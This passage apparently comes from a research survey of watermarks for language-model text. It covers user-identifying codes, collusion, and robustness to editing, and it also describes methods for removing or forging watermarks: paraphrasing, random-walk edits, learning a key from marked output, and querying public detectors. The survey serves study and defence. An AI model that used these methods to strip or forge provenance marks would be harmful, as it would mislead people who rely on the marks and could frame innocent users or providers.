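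An error-correcting code adds extra bits so that the detector can repair such mistakes. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) turn each 24-bit number into a secret codeword of 127 bits. Any two codewords differ in at least 35 places, so a reading with up to 17 wrong bits is still closest to the correct codeword. The software writes one bit per token by adding a bonus to the half of the vocabulary that stands for that bit. The detector reads the bits back, then searches the 16.8 million stored codewords for the nearest one in less than a tenth of a second.

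Inserting one word shifts all the bits after it, so comparing two strings of bits position by position no longer works. Janas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the distance between them by the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

A detector that picks the nearest codeword will always name a user, even if a human wrote the text. *CORE-BREW* (2026) warns that this can raise the false positive rate, so a detector should reject readings that are too far from every codeword. With a cut-off of 17 places, if unmarked text produced random bits, the chance of a reading falling close enough to any of the 16.8 million codewords would be about one in 16 billion.

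The detector can also use how close each vote was. A bit decided by 100 votes to 99 is much less certain than one decided by 100 to 0. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the clearer bits when searching for the best codeword. For 32-bit numbers in 200 tokens, adding such a code raised the share of numbers recovered in full from 19% to 80%. Letting each token vote on several bits helped further, and the complete method reached 90% in a separate test.

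*ArcMark* (Gilani, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) puts information about the whole number into every token. At each step, the software uses the key and the window to turn the user's number into a point on a circle and to scatter the vocabulary around the same circle. It then favours tokens near the point while keeping the average probabilities unchanged. The detector tries every possible number and picks the one whose points lie closest to the tokens in the text. *ArcMark* needs no codebook, but its decoding time grows exponentially with the length of the number, as *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) points out.

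Gilani and colleagues also calculate how much information any distortion-free watermark could carry in a simplified case. If the model chooses each token with equal probability from two random tokens in a very large vocabulary, the limit is about 0.28 bits per token, although each choice has one bit of entropy. Much of the entropy is unusable because the detector doesn't know which two tokens were available. A 20-bit number would need at least 72 such tokens.

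### How much 200 tokens can carry

The table shows how often detectors recovered the whole number from texts of 200 tokens.

| Method | Number | Unedited | Edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook search | 20 bits | 99.8% | random words inserted, 10% of the tokens | nearly 60% |
| WeaveMark | 16 bits | 96.6% | synonyms for 10% of the tokens | 86.0% |
| ArcMark | 16 bits | 97.0% | 30% of sentences translated into French and back | 79.8% |

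The edits and models differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The codebook method is also the only one of the three that distorts the text. It adds a bonus of 6 to some tokens' scores and then always takes the highest-scoring token. In the Newton sentence, "Mathematica" leads the wrong word by only 4.6, so the method would choose the wrong word whenever only that word got the bonus. Janas and colleagues found that a language model rated marked reviews and social media posts about as highly as unmarked ones, but such texts leave more freedom in word choice than a factual article does.

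Numbers are harder to recover from shorter texts, especially texts written by models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. From 127 tokens, the recommended codebook method recovered at least 97.5% of 24-bit numbers for base models, but only 62% and 76% for two instruction-trained models. At 200 tokens, those two rates rose to 91% and 97%. *ArcMark* recovered 60% of its 16-bit numbers from 50 unedited tokens and 90% from 100. After the translation, it recovered 26% and 51%.

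A detector that recovers the wrong number can lead to a false accusation. After the translation, *ArcMark*'s detector recovered a wrong number from about one in five 200-token texts. If all 65,536 possible numbers were assigned to users, each of those errors would point to an innocent user. If a provider had only 1,000 users and left the other numbers unassigned, a random wrong number would match a real user only about once in 65 errors. The detector could also decline to name anyone when the best match is weak.

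### When customers compare their copies

Suppose the publisher plants different invented entries in the copies for licensees A, B and C. A and B can collude by comparing their copies and deleting every entry that only one of them has.

The publisher can prepare for this by giving some entries to A and B but not to C, and doing the same for the other two pairs. A and B cannot find their shared entries by comparing copies, and if the leaked archive still contains those entries, it points to A and B and clears C. This works for three customers, but 100 customers could form about 75 million groups of five.

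Mixing copies can also frame someone. Suppose a document has four places where the wording can take one of two forms, written as 0 and 1. A's copy has the pattern 0011 and B's has 0101. The copies match in the first and last places, but A and B can choose either form in the middle two. They can therefore produce 0111, which may be C's pattern. A collusion-resistant code has to identify at least one of the people who mixed the copies without accusing anyone else.

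The mathematician Gábor Tardos published an efficient code of this kind in 2003. For each place in the document, the owner secretly picks a probability p, usually near 0 or 1, and gives each customer a 1 there with that probability. When a leaked copy has a 1 in that place, every customer with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points and every customer with a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, a customer with a 1 gains 3 points and one with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent customer's average is

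0.1 · 3 − 0.9 · ⅓ = 0

The colluders had to take the leaked wording from their own copies, so their combined score rises with the number of places. The owner accuses anyone whose total score exceeds a cut-off.

Tardos's original code needs

100 · c² · ln(1/ε)

bits, where c is the largest number of colluders it can handle and ε is the risk of accusing any particular innocent customer. Five colluders and a risk of one in a million require about 35,000 bits. With a million customers, keeping the risk of accusing any innocent person at one in a million would take about 69,000.

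A page of 500 words has about 670 tokens. At *WeaveMark*'s rate of 32 bits per 200 tokens, it holds about 107 bits, so 35,000 bits would need more than 300 pages. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues showed in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that a code about one-fifth as long can achieve typical error rates. That reduces the text needed to about 65 pages for five colluders and ten pages for two. Code length still grows with the square of the number of colluders, and *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) notes that Tardos's construction had already reached the theoretical minimum for this growth.

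Such a code fits in a large archive but not in a two-page memo. The leak also has to contain enough of the archive. At the same rate, a code of 7,000 bits needs about 22 articles of 2,000 tokens each. Look-alike space characters would hold about 1,000 bits per page, but colluders could remove them all without comparing their copies. If nobody colludes, four bits can distinguish ten customers, and even a short memo can hold that many.

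Customers also have to trust the owner, who knows everyone's code and could frame a customer by fabricating a leaked copy. With a Tardos code, a dishonest owner could do this without fabricating a copy, by lying about the secret probabilities, which changes the scores.

### When users of one model combine their texts

Chatbot users usually receive different answers, so they have no copies of the same text to compare, but they can still combine passages. Cohen and colleagues give the example of three people who write a legal brief together, each borrowing from ChatGPT and editing the result. Their method is designed to identify at least one of the three without accusing any user outside the group. The ordinary test for the presence of a watermark still works, so a short passage can show that the model was involved even if only a longer one can identify the user.

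Their proof covers groups of colluders, but the amount of text it requires grows in proportion to

c² · log²(c) · log(n)

where n is the number of users. Going from two colluders to five multiplies it by about 34. The formula omits constant factors, so it does not give a number of pages. The colluders need not be different people, since one person can open five accounts.

### Should a text identify its user?

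Providers sometimes need to know which user generated a text, as well as whether their model wrote it. Cohen and colleagues describe a chatbot that runs romance scams and moves to another messaging platform whenever one bans it. If a mark in its messages identified the account behind them, the model's provider could close the account. Fu and Russell say such marks could also let providers find spammers without monitoring every customer's requests.

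The same mark could expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Fu and Russell mention people who have a model rephrase a text to hide who wrote it. A whistleblower who did this would unknowingly attach an account number to the complaint. Even if the provider deleted its logs after 30 days, the number would remain in copies of the text that other people hold.

Deleting the table that links numbers to accounts would help only partly. Anyone with the key could still see that two anonymous texts came from the same account, and other evidence might reveal who wrote one of them. Giving each conversation a new number would prevent this but take more bits. A service with a billion conversations a day would need 39 bits to number a year's worth, more than the 32 that *WeaveMark* recovered from 90% of its 200-token texts.

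Anthropic avoids the problem by putting no user information in Claude's watermark. The EU's marking duty does not require any.

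## How much editing does a watermark survive?

Changing one word in a marked text can spoil several of the detector's scores. Each score depends on a token and the h tokens in its window, so it stays intact only if all h + 1 of them do. If someone replaces a share e of the tokens at random, the share of scores that survive is about

(1 − e)^(h + 1)

Sander and colleagues use this formula in their work on TextSeal2. The damaged positions score no higher on average than unmarked text.

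| Tokens replaced | Scores left, window of 1 token | Scores left, window of 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% |

A longer text can make up for the loss. If a share s of the scores survives, the signal shrinks to s times its original size while the noise stays the same, so the text has to be 1/s² times as long to give the same evidence. With a four-token window, the text has to be about 3 times as long after 10% replacement and 18 times as long after 25%. With a one-token window, those figures fall to 1.5 and 3.2.

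### OpenAI's editing tests

OpenAI tested textGrain on 400-token texts before and after editing. 樊 reports that the detector found the watermark in 92% of the unedited texts, in 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and in 17% after synonyms replaced 25%.

These results are somewhat better than the formula would suggest for a window of four tokens, the length Dao and colleagues used when they rebuilt textGrain. Suppose every text carries an equally strong mark and the scores follow a normal curve. A detection rate of 92% at a false positive rate of 1% then means that marked texts score, on average, 3.7 standard deviations above unmarked ones. Reducing that gap to 59% of its size would lower the detection rate to 45%, and reducing it to 24% would lower the rate to 7%.

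The difference probably arises because some texts have a stronger mark than detection requires. If the strength of the mark varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the same scale, the predicted rates are 66% and 13%, close to OpenAI's. A window of two tokens with no variation in strength would give 65% and 23%, which fits about as well, so the tests don't show which window OpenAI uses.

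Edits do more damage in predictable text, where the mark is weak to begin with. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analyse this for a text of n tokens in which a share n^(−p) of the scores survives and the model's most likely token always has a probability of about 1 − n^(−q). As texts grow longer, some test can detect textGrain if

p + q < 1/2

and a Gumbel-max watermark if

2p + q < 1

In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely token has a probability of 97.5%, q equals 0.4. The boundary then falls at 40% of scores surviving for textGrain and about 6% for Gumbel-max. These percentages are only rough because the theorems ignore constant factors.

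### Why not use a short window?

The formula favours the shortest possible window, and a watermark can also work without one. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) proposes a single green list for the whole text. It notes that replacing every second token with a synonym ruins a detector that depends on the preceding token, because each remaining original token then follows a replaced one. With a fixed list, half of the tokens would keep their scores.

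However, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) explain in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* that longer windows hide the pattern better because the same window recurs less often. A fixed list is the easiest to reverse-engineer because each green word is green everywhere. An outsider who works out the list can remove or forge the watermark.

Weakening a watermark takes far fewer changes when the editor can see the marks. The forum post *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* considers a mark that appears in 43% of possible places in ordinary text and 75% in marked text. A detector needs about 65 places to reach odds of a million to one that the text is marked. If the editor reverses enough marks to lower the share to 65%, the detector needs 189 places for the same odds. This takes reversing only 13% of the marks, while an editor replacing words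 blindly would have to change about 31% of all the places to lower the share as much.

At 55%, the post's test fails however long the text is, because it compares two fixed possibilities, 43% and 75%, and 55% is closer to 43%. A test designed to allow for tampering still works, but needs about 1,800 places.

Short windows also increase the number of keys with high false-alarm rates and make one key's preferences recur more often. Sander and colleagues therefore used a window of three tokens in their main tests and tried merging keys with different window lengths. Edits lower the scores from long windows first, so comparing scores across window lengths gives a rough estimate of how much of a text has changed. Across 1,000 answers with 12% of the tokens replaced, the estimate was 11.6% using windows of two and ten tokens. For single answers of 200 tokens, the median estimate was only 8.7%.

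The long window makes the watermark more fragile. With 12% of the text replaced, the mixed version detected 31% of the answers, compared with 58% for two keys with three-token windows.

### From synonyms to full rewriting

Sander and colleagues also compared three schemes on 200-token answers, first with random word substitutions and then after a small language model paraphrased the answers. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

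| Scheme | Unedited | 10% substituted | 20% substituted | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal | 82% | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| textGrain | 91% | 63% | 24% | 5% |
| TextSeal2 | 92% | 64% | 27% | 6% |

The paraphrasing model, with 3 billion parameters, is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The better schemes lose their lead when it rewrites a text, because almost no sequence of four tokens stays intact. The researchers again had to rebuild textGrain, but their version's results after substitution are consistent with OpenAI's.

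Stronger watermarks survive synonym replacement better. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several schemes, including their own green-list watermark with a bonus of 3. They replaced 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms, which is well under 30% of all tokens. Given enough text, most of the schemes still had detection rates above 85% at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. But such a large bonus lowered a small model's score on school mathematics from 81% to 78%, and on programming problems from 55% to 50%.

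The same researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrase the texts. Their own watermark's detection rate fell below 10% with either model at window lengths of one, two and four tokens. The shortest window kept the most signal, but none of the schemes they tested remained reliably detectable.

Some published results look better because they use a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 for green lists after one kind of paraphrasing, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector found only 48% of the same texts.

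The definition of removal matters as much. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) attacked 100 texts marked with a single fixed green list and counted a mark as removed only if the text's z-score fell below 0, although even unmarked text often scores above 0. By that standard, Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model, removed 23% of the marks. But the highest z-score after paraphrasing was 3.54, so a detector with a cut-off of 4 would have missed all 100 texts.

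### Translation and cutting

A one-way translation removes nearly every token that carried the mark, so a watermark based on exact words becomes almost undetectable. Translating the text back may restore many of the original words. In Ng and colleagues' tests, the average z-score was 8.4 for the marked texts and 6.0 to 6.5 after a round trip through French, German or Spanish, so many texts were still detectable. Their fixed green list helped, because a restored word counts even if its neighbours have changed.

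Watermarks with windows generally survive editing less well. In Kwok and colleagues' tests on document collections, translating text into Chinese and back removed almost all evidence of WARD's two-token watermark. Park and colleagues found that round-trip translation and summarisation damaged WeaveMark's hidden numbers far more than cutting a text short or pasting parts of it into another document.

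Cutting text does little damage to the watermark because it leaves the remaining windows intact. If someone deletes the second half of a text, the z-score falls to about 71% of its original value. With a four-token window, replacing half of the tokens at random would reduce the z-score to only 3% of its original value. Copying three paragraphs out of a long answer is therefore much easier to detect than rewording the whole answer.

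### Tying the mark to meaning

"Grey" and "overcast" mean nearly the same in a weather report, but an ordinary watermark treats them as unrelated. Meaning-based watermarks use embeddings to give similar words or passages similar treatment, so that a paraphrase keeps more of the signal.

A watermark can be based on the meaning of the preceding text, the next word or a whole sentence. Schäfer and colleagues explain that a scheme called SIR turns the preceding text into a vector and uses it to compute the bonus for each possible next word. Rewording the preceding text then leads to similar bonuses, but a synonym can still get a different bonus from the word it replaces. X-SIR fixes this by giving all the words in a group of similar words the same bonus.

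SemStamp marks each sentence by having the model rewrite it until its vector falls in a region that the key allows, which is slow. A later version, k-SemStamp, took about twelve times as long to generate text as DEW, a method by Schäfer and colleagues. For 2.1% of sentences, k-SemStamp reached its limit of 100 attempts and used the last one regardless. DEW uses the key to scramble the vectors of the preceding text and each candidate word, then compares them. It had the highest detection rates after translation in Schäfer and colleagues' tests. However, it adds to the logits, so it changes how often the model uses each word.

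Other researchers have added watermarks based on meaning to finished text or to existing schemes. *PostMark* (2024) describes a method that works without access to a model's probabilities. It chooses words that suit a finished text's meaning and has a language model work them in. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) combines SynthID-Text with a signal like SIR's. The combination raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed watermarks and false alarms, by 11.1% across four kinds of attack.

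PASA is designed to survive paraphrasing without distorting the model's probabilities. Ai and He sort the vocabulary into four clusters of words with similar embeddings. Before each token, the software adds up the probabilities of the words in each cluster and draws a cluster using the key and the clusters of the preceding tokens. It then picks a word from that cluster with fresh random numbers.

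To limit false alarms, the software caps the probability of drawing any one cluster. Suppose the clusters have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the cap is 30%. The software draws the first cluster 30% of the time and treats the other 20% as overflow, which carries no mark. When the overflow comes up, the software chooses a word from the clusters that exceeded the cap, here only the first. The first cluster therefore still comes up 50% of the time in total, the probability the model assigned it.

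The detector estimates the probabilities with a smaller model, repeats the draws and counts how often they match the clusters in the text. If a replacement word stays in the same cluster with probability c, the share of scores that survive rises to roughly

(1 − e·(1 − c))^(h + 1)

For example, if editing changes 25% of the tokens but 70% of the replacements fall in the same clusters as the original tokens, a watermark with a four-token window keeps about 68% of its scores instead of 24%.

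Ai and He tested PASA against DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphraser built by Krishna and colleagues. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, first for heavy rewording alone and then for heavy rewording and reordering together.

| Method | Reworded | Reworded and reordered |
|---|---|---|
| PASA | 59% | 54% |
| Green lists | 48% | 31% |
| AWTI, an earlier meaning-based scheme | 47% | 14% |
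| Exp-edit, a distortion-free scheme built to resist edits | 41% | 12% |

The text of the paper gives PASA 56% and 59% in the same two tests, but the ranking is the same. PASA's advantage is specific to paraphrasing. When a model replaced only individual words, PASA detected 80% to 93% of the texts from Llama 2, and Exp-edit detected 87% to 94%. Exp-edit's text was much less natural by the usual measure, perplexity, which was 23.4 compared with 11.4 for PASA and 12.4 for unmarked text.

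PASA's coarse clusters have a drawback that these averages don't show. With four clusters and a window of three tokens, there are only 4³ = 64 possible histories, so the software keeps reusing the same few random numbers. A single key could then favour the same kinds of words in everything a provider generates, even though the probabilities are right on average over keys. Ai and He acknowledge that a very short window may make the text less coherent. A window of eight tokens would allow 65,536 histories, but lengthening it from three to eight cut their detection rate after heavy word replacement from 72% to 15%.

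PASA also needs a detector model that splits text into tokens the same way as the original model, and it works poorly on very short texts. DIPPER dates from 2023, so PASA's lead might not hold against a current paraphrasing model.

### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text.

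"Watermarks in the Sand" assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the prompt. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that a reasonable number of these changes can turn any good answer into almost any other.

The attacker then takes a random walk. At each step, a program makes a small change and keeps it only if the answer is still good. After enough steps, the final text no longer depends on where the walk started, just as a well-shuffled deck no longer depends on its original order. The key influenced only the starting text, so the detector flags the final text no more often than it flags unmarked text.

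The attacker does not need the key or any knowledge of the scheme, and the models that make and judge the changes can be weaker than the watermarked model. Zhang and colleagues used this attack to remove three published watermarks with little loss of text quality. They expect its assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

The argument also applies to watermarks placed in the meaning of the text. If all good answers to a question share some meaning, a detector that looks for it will also flag good answers written by people. If good answers differ in meaning, the random walk can move between them.

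The assumption about small changes is harder to verify than the one about judging quality. A mathematical problem may have two good solutions with no series of small, correct changes leading from one to the other. The theorem also doesn't give the number of steps a particular text needs. In practice, though, an attacker rarely has to take that many, because the score only has to fall below the cut-off. OpenAI's detector missed five out of six texts after one word in four had been changed.

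Some schemes still have proofs of robustness, which do not contradict Zhang and colleagues because the proofs limit what the attacker may do. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* gives such a guarantee for a fixed green list, where replacing a token can lower the green count by at most one. Suppose the list covers half the vocabulary, a 400-token text has 280 green tokens, and the detection cut-off is z = 4, or 240 green tokens. Even an editor who knows the list has to replace more than 40 tokens to avoid detection. One who doesn't know it would have to replace about half the text, since half of the new tokens will be green by chance. The guarantee does not cover an editor who replaces the whole text.

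Other proofs limit the attacker's ability instead of the number of edits. They assume that the attacker cannot produce equally good text without the marked model, so removing the mark must damage quality. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because an attacker who could write equally good text without the model would not need to remove the mark.

Cheap language models make that assumption hard to defend for everyday writing. A commenter on *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* found a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model offered at $0.30 per million generated tokens. At that price, rewriting a 400-token text costs about a hundredth of a cent. The rewriting model can also be weaker than the original, since it only has to preserve the ideas. Someone could have the best available model solve a difficult problem and a much weaker one reword the solution.

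The assumption is more plausible where rewording is risky, as in a contract or a technical specification, because a weak model may introduce mistakes. But the careful wording in these texts also leaves less choice of tokens, so their watermark is weaker even before editing. In Luan and colleagues' tests, paraphrased texts mostly stayed close to the originals in meaning, but an expert might still find them worse.

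The rewriting model may add a watermark of its own, but with an unmarked open-weight model, no watermark need remain.

### Models that people run themselves

Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off a watermark that acts during word selection, so they don't have to edit the text. A developer can instead build the mark into the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. GaussMark adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of them before release. To test a text, the developer calculates how each of those weights would need to change to make the text more likely, and checks whether these changes point in the same direction as the noise. Text from the marked model tends to show this match. The test requires running the model, so it is slower than looking up green tokens.

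Another approach adds small secret numbers to the model's final layer, which slightly raises the logits of some tokens in every context. This works much like a weak, fixed green list, and generating marked text requires no special software. A user who doesn't know the secret numbers can try to mask them by adding more noise, but enough noise to do this also makes the model write worse.

Developers could also train a model on watermarked text, which can make the model more likely to produce the tokens that the watermark favors. But users often train open-weight models further, and this can weaken a watermark in the weights even if nobody is trying to remove it.

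Putting a watermark in a model's weights makes no difference if the user paraphrases the output with another model. Developers also can't add a watermark to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and people can keep using those copies to write or rewrite text without one.

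## Can a watermark be forged?

A forged watermark can make a text appear to come from a company's model when it did not. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) give the examples of inserting a name into a defamatory sentence and fabricating evidence that a firm complied with a rule. Forgery also weakens genuine detections, because a company whose model did write something harmful can say that someone else added the watermark.

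### Learning the pattern from marked text

A forger can collect a model's marked output and compare it with ordinary text to estimate which words the key favours. Milis and colleagues tested a statistical method of this kind. It forged most texts when the watermark's window was two tokens long, but at most 3% when it was three. Longer windows recur less often, so the forger needs far more text to learn which words the key favours after each one.

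Newer methods need less data. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes one that used 2,000 marked texts to match what an earlier method achieved with 10,000. In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on only 100 pairs, each an unmarked text and a marked paraphrase of it. Against PF, a distortion-free scheme related to Gumbel-max, 62% of the model's rewritten texts kept their meaning and were detected as marked. The figure was about 6% for a model trained only to imitate 10,000 marked paraphrases.

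Which scheme best resists forgery depends on the attack. A smaller model imitating the 10,000 paraphrases succeeded 36% of the time against ordinary green lists, 14% against a fixed green list, which should have been the easiest to learn, and 6.5% against PF. PF's lead disappeared when Huang and colleagues used their own method, but a hundred paraphrases of 500 tokens are very little text for learning which tokens a key favors. Testing the forgeries with an unrelated key would show whether the model had learned the pattern or was producing text that the detector flags too readily.

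Forged text may also read badly. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a green-list detector accepted 98–100% of one method's forgeries, but only 47–64% both passed the detector and met an automatic quality standard. That method also needs the marked model's token probabilities, which chatbot users normally can't see. In all these experiments, the researchers attacked their own copies of the schemes, not a company's live service.

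### Changing a few words of a genuine text

Forgery is much easier when the forger starts with a text that already carries the mark. Adding "not" or replacing a name can reverse what the text claims while hardly affecting its score. In a 400-token text with a Gumbel-max watermark, a four-token window and half a bit of entropy per token, the mark adds at least 89 points to the expected score. Changing one token affects the scores of at most five tokens, which together contribute about one of those points.

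A watermark that survives editing also lets a forger alter marked text and have it still attributed to the company whose model wrote the original. When Milis and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in marked texts at random, the detector still flagged 97% of the texts. It flagged 93% after 10% replacement and 73% after 20%. These rates are good for tracing lightly edited text, but they are also the forger's success rates. Replacing 5% of a 360-token answer changes 18 tokens, enough to alter many of its names and figures.

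Watermarks based on meaning can make the problem worse. PASA, a scheme by Ai and He, sorts the vocabulary into four clusters, and replacing a word with another from the same cluster does not change any score. Embeddings often place opposites such as "rose" and "fell" close together because they occur in similar sentences. A forger might therefore reverse the meaning of a financial report without lowering its score.

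Signed metadata does not prevent this because, as Puccetti points out, a forger can remove the metadata and then alter the text. Another idea is to combine a durable mark with a fragile one and look for a gap between their scores. Milis and colleagues tried this with windows of different lengths and reported a negative result, because the fragile mark weakened detection more than the comparison helped. The comparison also would not reveal a single changed word, which spoils only 11 of 400 scores even with a ten-token window.

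### Asking the model to repeat a text

A user can also paste in a text and ask the model to repeat it. Exact copying leaves the model almost no choice of words, so the copy carries almost no watermark. Suppose the correct next token always has a probability of 99.9% and one other token has the remaining 0.1%. Under the Gumbel-max rule, a 400-token copy would then score about 3 points higher on average than unmarked text of the same length, whose scores have a standard deviation of 20.

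Rewording or translating text gives the model more choice of words, which can produce a strong watermark. Someone could write a false accusation, have Claude polish it and present the result as Claude's own claim. The watermark would be genuine, so a detector could not reveal the deception. Only a record of the conversation could show who supplied the accusation.

### What a public detector gives away

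There are good reasons to let everyone test for a watermark. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, mention a patient who doesn't want to send a medical summary to the company that may have generated it, and a court that can't rely on the accused company's own test. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) adds that people would no longer have to trust providers not to falsely certify a text as AI-generated. The paper also warns that outsiders might use a public detector to work out the watermark and spread text that damages the provider's reputation.

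The simplest way to let anyone test for a watermark would be to publish the secret key, but anyone could then mark any text. Fairoze and colleagues expect attackers would flood the internet with marked human writing until the detector became useless. *DHMark* (2026) therefore distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can run it but only the provider can create a valid mark.

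A forger who doesn't have the key can still use a detector's responses as a guide. Milis and colleagues measured how much this helps, starting with human-written answers of about 220 tokens and a detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often the forged text passed as watermarked. Without access to the detector, it passed at most 0.4% of the time.

| Scheme | Yes-or-no answers | Token scores, whole text rewritten | Token scores, 10% of words replaced |
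|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one key | 0.6% | 20.8% | 56.3% |
| Gumbel-max, two keys | 0.3% | 6.2% | 48.3% |
| Green lists, one key | 1.1% | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| Green lists, two keys | 0.9% | 38.8% | 1.9% |

Green-list watermarks are hard to forge with small edits because each green token adds only one to the count. A 220-token text needs about 20 more green tokens than expected by chance to be flagged, and replacing 10% of the words gives only about 22 opportunities to add them. Under the Gumbel-max rule, by contrast, one well-chosen word can add several points to the detection score.

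A p-value for the whole text reveals almost as much as token scores, because a forger can compare the p-values of two versions to see what a word contributes. Yes-or-no answers seem far safer, but the attackers in these tests used them only to decide when to stop. Luan and colleagues cite older research on how repeated yes-or-no answers can leak a watermark's secrets. A more methodical forger might do better than the table suggests, so a public detection service would need to limit queries.

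### Hiding a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues replace the shared secret with a digital signature, which only the provider can create but anyone can check. The model first writes an opening block of 16 or 32 characters as usual. The software hashes this block, signs the hash with the provider's secret key and adds error correction, which gives a string of 328 or 360 bits. It then hides the string in the text that follows by having the model write versions of each new block until one hashes to the next one or two bits.

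Anyone can check a text by cutting it into the same blocks, hashing them to recover the bits, and verifying the signature with the provider's public key. False positives almost never occur. One signature requires about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, far more than most chatbot replies contain.

The scheme is also fragile because each block's hash depends on all the blocks before it. One changed character scrambles the bits that follow, and the error correction can repair only a couple of blocks. The proof of robustness requires an unaltered stretch of text twice as long as the signed passage. This fragility helps against the forger who inserts "not", but only if the word falls inside the signed passage.

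Fairoze and colleagues write that a forgery would have to consist overwhelmingly of copied text, but their proof does not establish this. The signature covers only the opening block of 16 or 32 characters, and the information needed to fit other text to it is public. The proof therefore does not rule out a forgery that keeps the block and its signature but changes everything else. *DHMark* claims only that a positive result shows that a text contains evidence the provider authorised, not that the provider produced the whole document.

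The effect on quality is disputed. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo rated signed and ordinary text about equally. Luan and colleagues found that the method made a small model's writing much worse, raising its perplexity from 5 to 1,885, and that none of the model's programs worked. One likely reason is that the model has to keep writing until the signature is complete, even if it has already finished its answer.

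A provider could instead sign a summary of the text's meaning, so the signature would survive rewording. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) analyses such a design for images. The design is secure only if nobody can find different content with the same summary. Milis and colleagues describe such watermarks as possible in principle but impractical so far.

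### Testing a text without showing it to the provider

VOW, the green-list scheme by Luan and colleagues, leaves the key with the provider but hides the text from it. The checker lists every token in the text together with the two tokens before it. For each such group x, the checker computes a number H(x) and disguises it with a random secret r. The provider's detection service applies its key k, and the checker then removes the disguise:

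a = H(x)ʳ, sent to the service

b = aᵏ, returned by the service

b^(1/r) = H(x)ᵏ, computed by the checker

A hash of the last value determines whether the token is green. The checker learns the colour of each token but not the key, and runs the statistical test without the service's help. The service receives only disguised numbers, so it learns how many groups the text contains, which account sent them and when, but nothing else about the text.

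The checker also must know that the service used the right key. Before marking any text, the provider signs and publishes a setup record that fixes the key, the window, the statistical test and the cut-off. The record contains a public counterpart of the key, not the key itself. Each reply comes with a proof that the service used the key fixed by the record. The service can refuse to answer, but it can't switch keys to disown an embarrassing text. A court that has the text, the exchange and the setup record can repeat the whole check without the provider.

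The committed key does not guarantee that the provider marks everything it promised to mark, or that its model wrote every text that passes. The checker learns the colour of each token, so a forger can use the service to choose green tokens from among plausible words. With half of all tokens green, at least one of two candidates is green 75% of the time. Luan and colleagues built 1,000 texts this way. All of them passed, and they read almost as naturally as ordinary marked text.

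Each forgery took about 450 sequential queries for 300 scored tokens, whereas an honest checker sends all 300 tokens at once. The service could therefore limit the number of requests. But it can't detect that someone is testing variations of the same sentence, because the protocol hides all submitted text to protect honest checkers' privacy.

### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues use two keys and publish a detector for only one of them. The software chooses between the keys at random for each token, so a genuine text should score about equally under both. A forger who relies on the public detector raises the public score but not the private one. The provider can look for this imbalance:

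T = S_public − S_private

To judge whether T is suspiciously large, the provider randomly swaps the two scores at each token, recalculates T and repeats this 50,000 times. If fewer than one in 1,000 of the shuffled values are as large as the original T, the provider treats the text as forged. This test wrongly flagged 0.17% of genuine marked texts.

In one test, the forger replaced up to 20% of the words in human-written texts, guided by token scores. The public detector accepted 99% of the results, and the full detector accepted 85%. The imbalance test then caught most of those, leaving 19% that fooled the provider. A more careful forger, who stopped soon after passing the public test, succeeded 45% of the time. That rate is too high for a mark meant to serve as evidence, although Milis and colleagues call the provider's risk bounded. Their case for a public detector is much stronger if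 the detector gives only yes-or-no answers.

The imbalance test also does nothing about a few changed words in a genuine text, because such edits affect both halves equally.

The table compares detection rates for the three proposals. The edits replaced 30% of eligible words with synonyms in the first two rows and randomly replaced 10% of tokens in the others. Models and false positive rates also differ, so small differences in detection rates mean little.

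| Method | Unedited text | After word edits | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in the text | 97% at 1,000 tokens | fails | fails |
| VOW | 94% at 100 tokens, 99% at 200 | over 85% with enough text | under 10% |
| Split key, public half | 25% at 100 tokens, 91% at about 360 | 68% | 8% |
| Split key, both halves | 58% at 100 tokens, 98% at about 360 | 93% | 18% |

### False claims to a document collection

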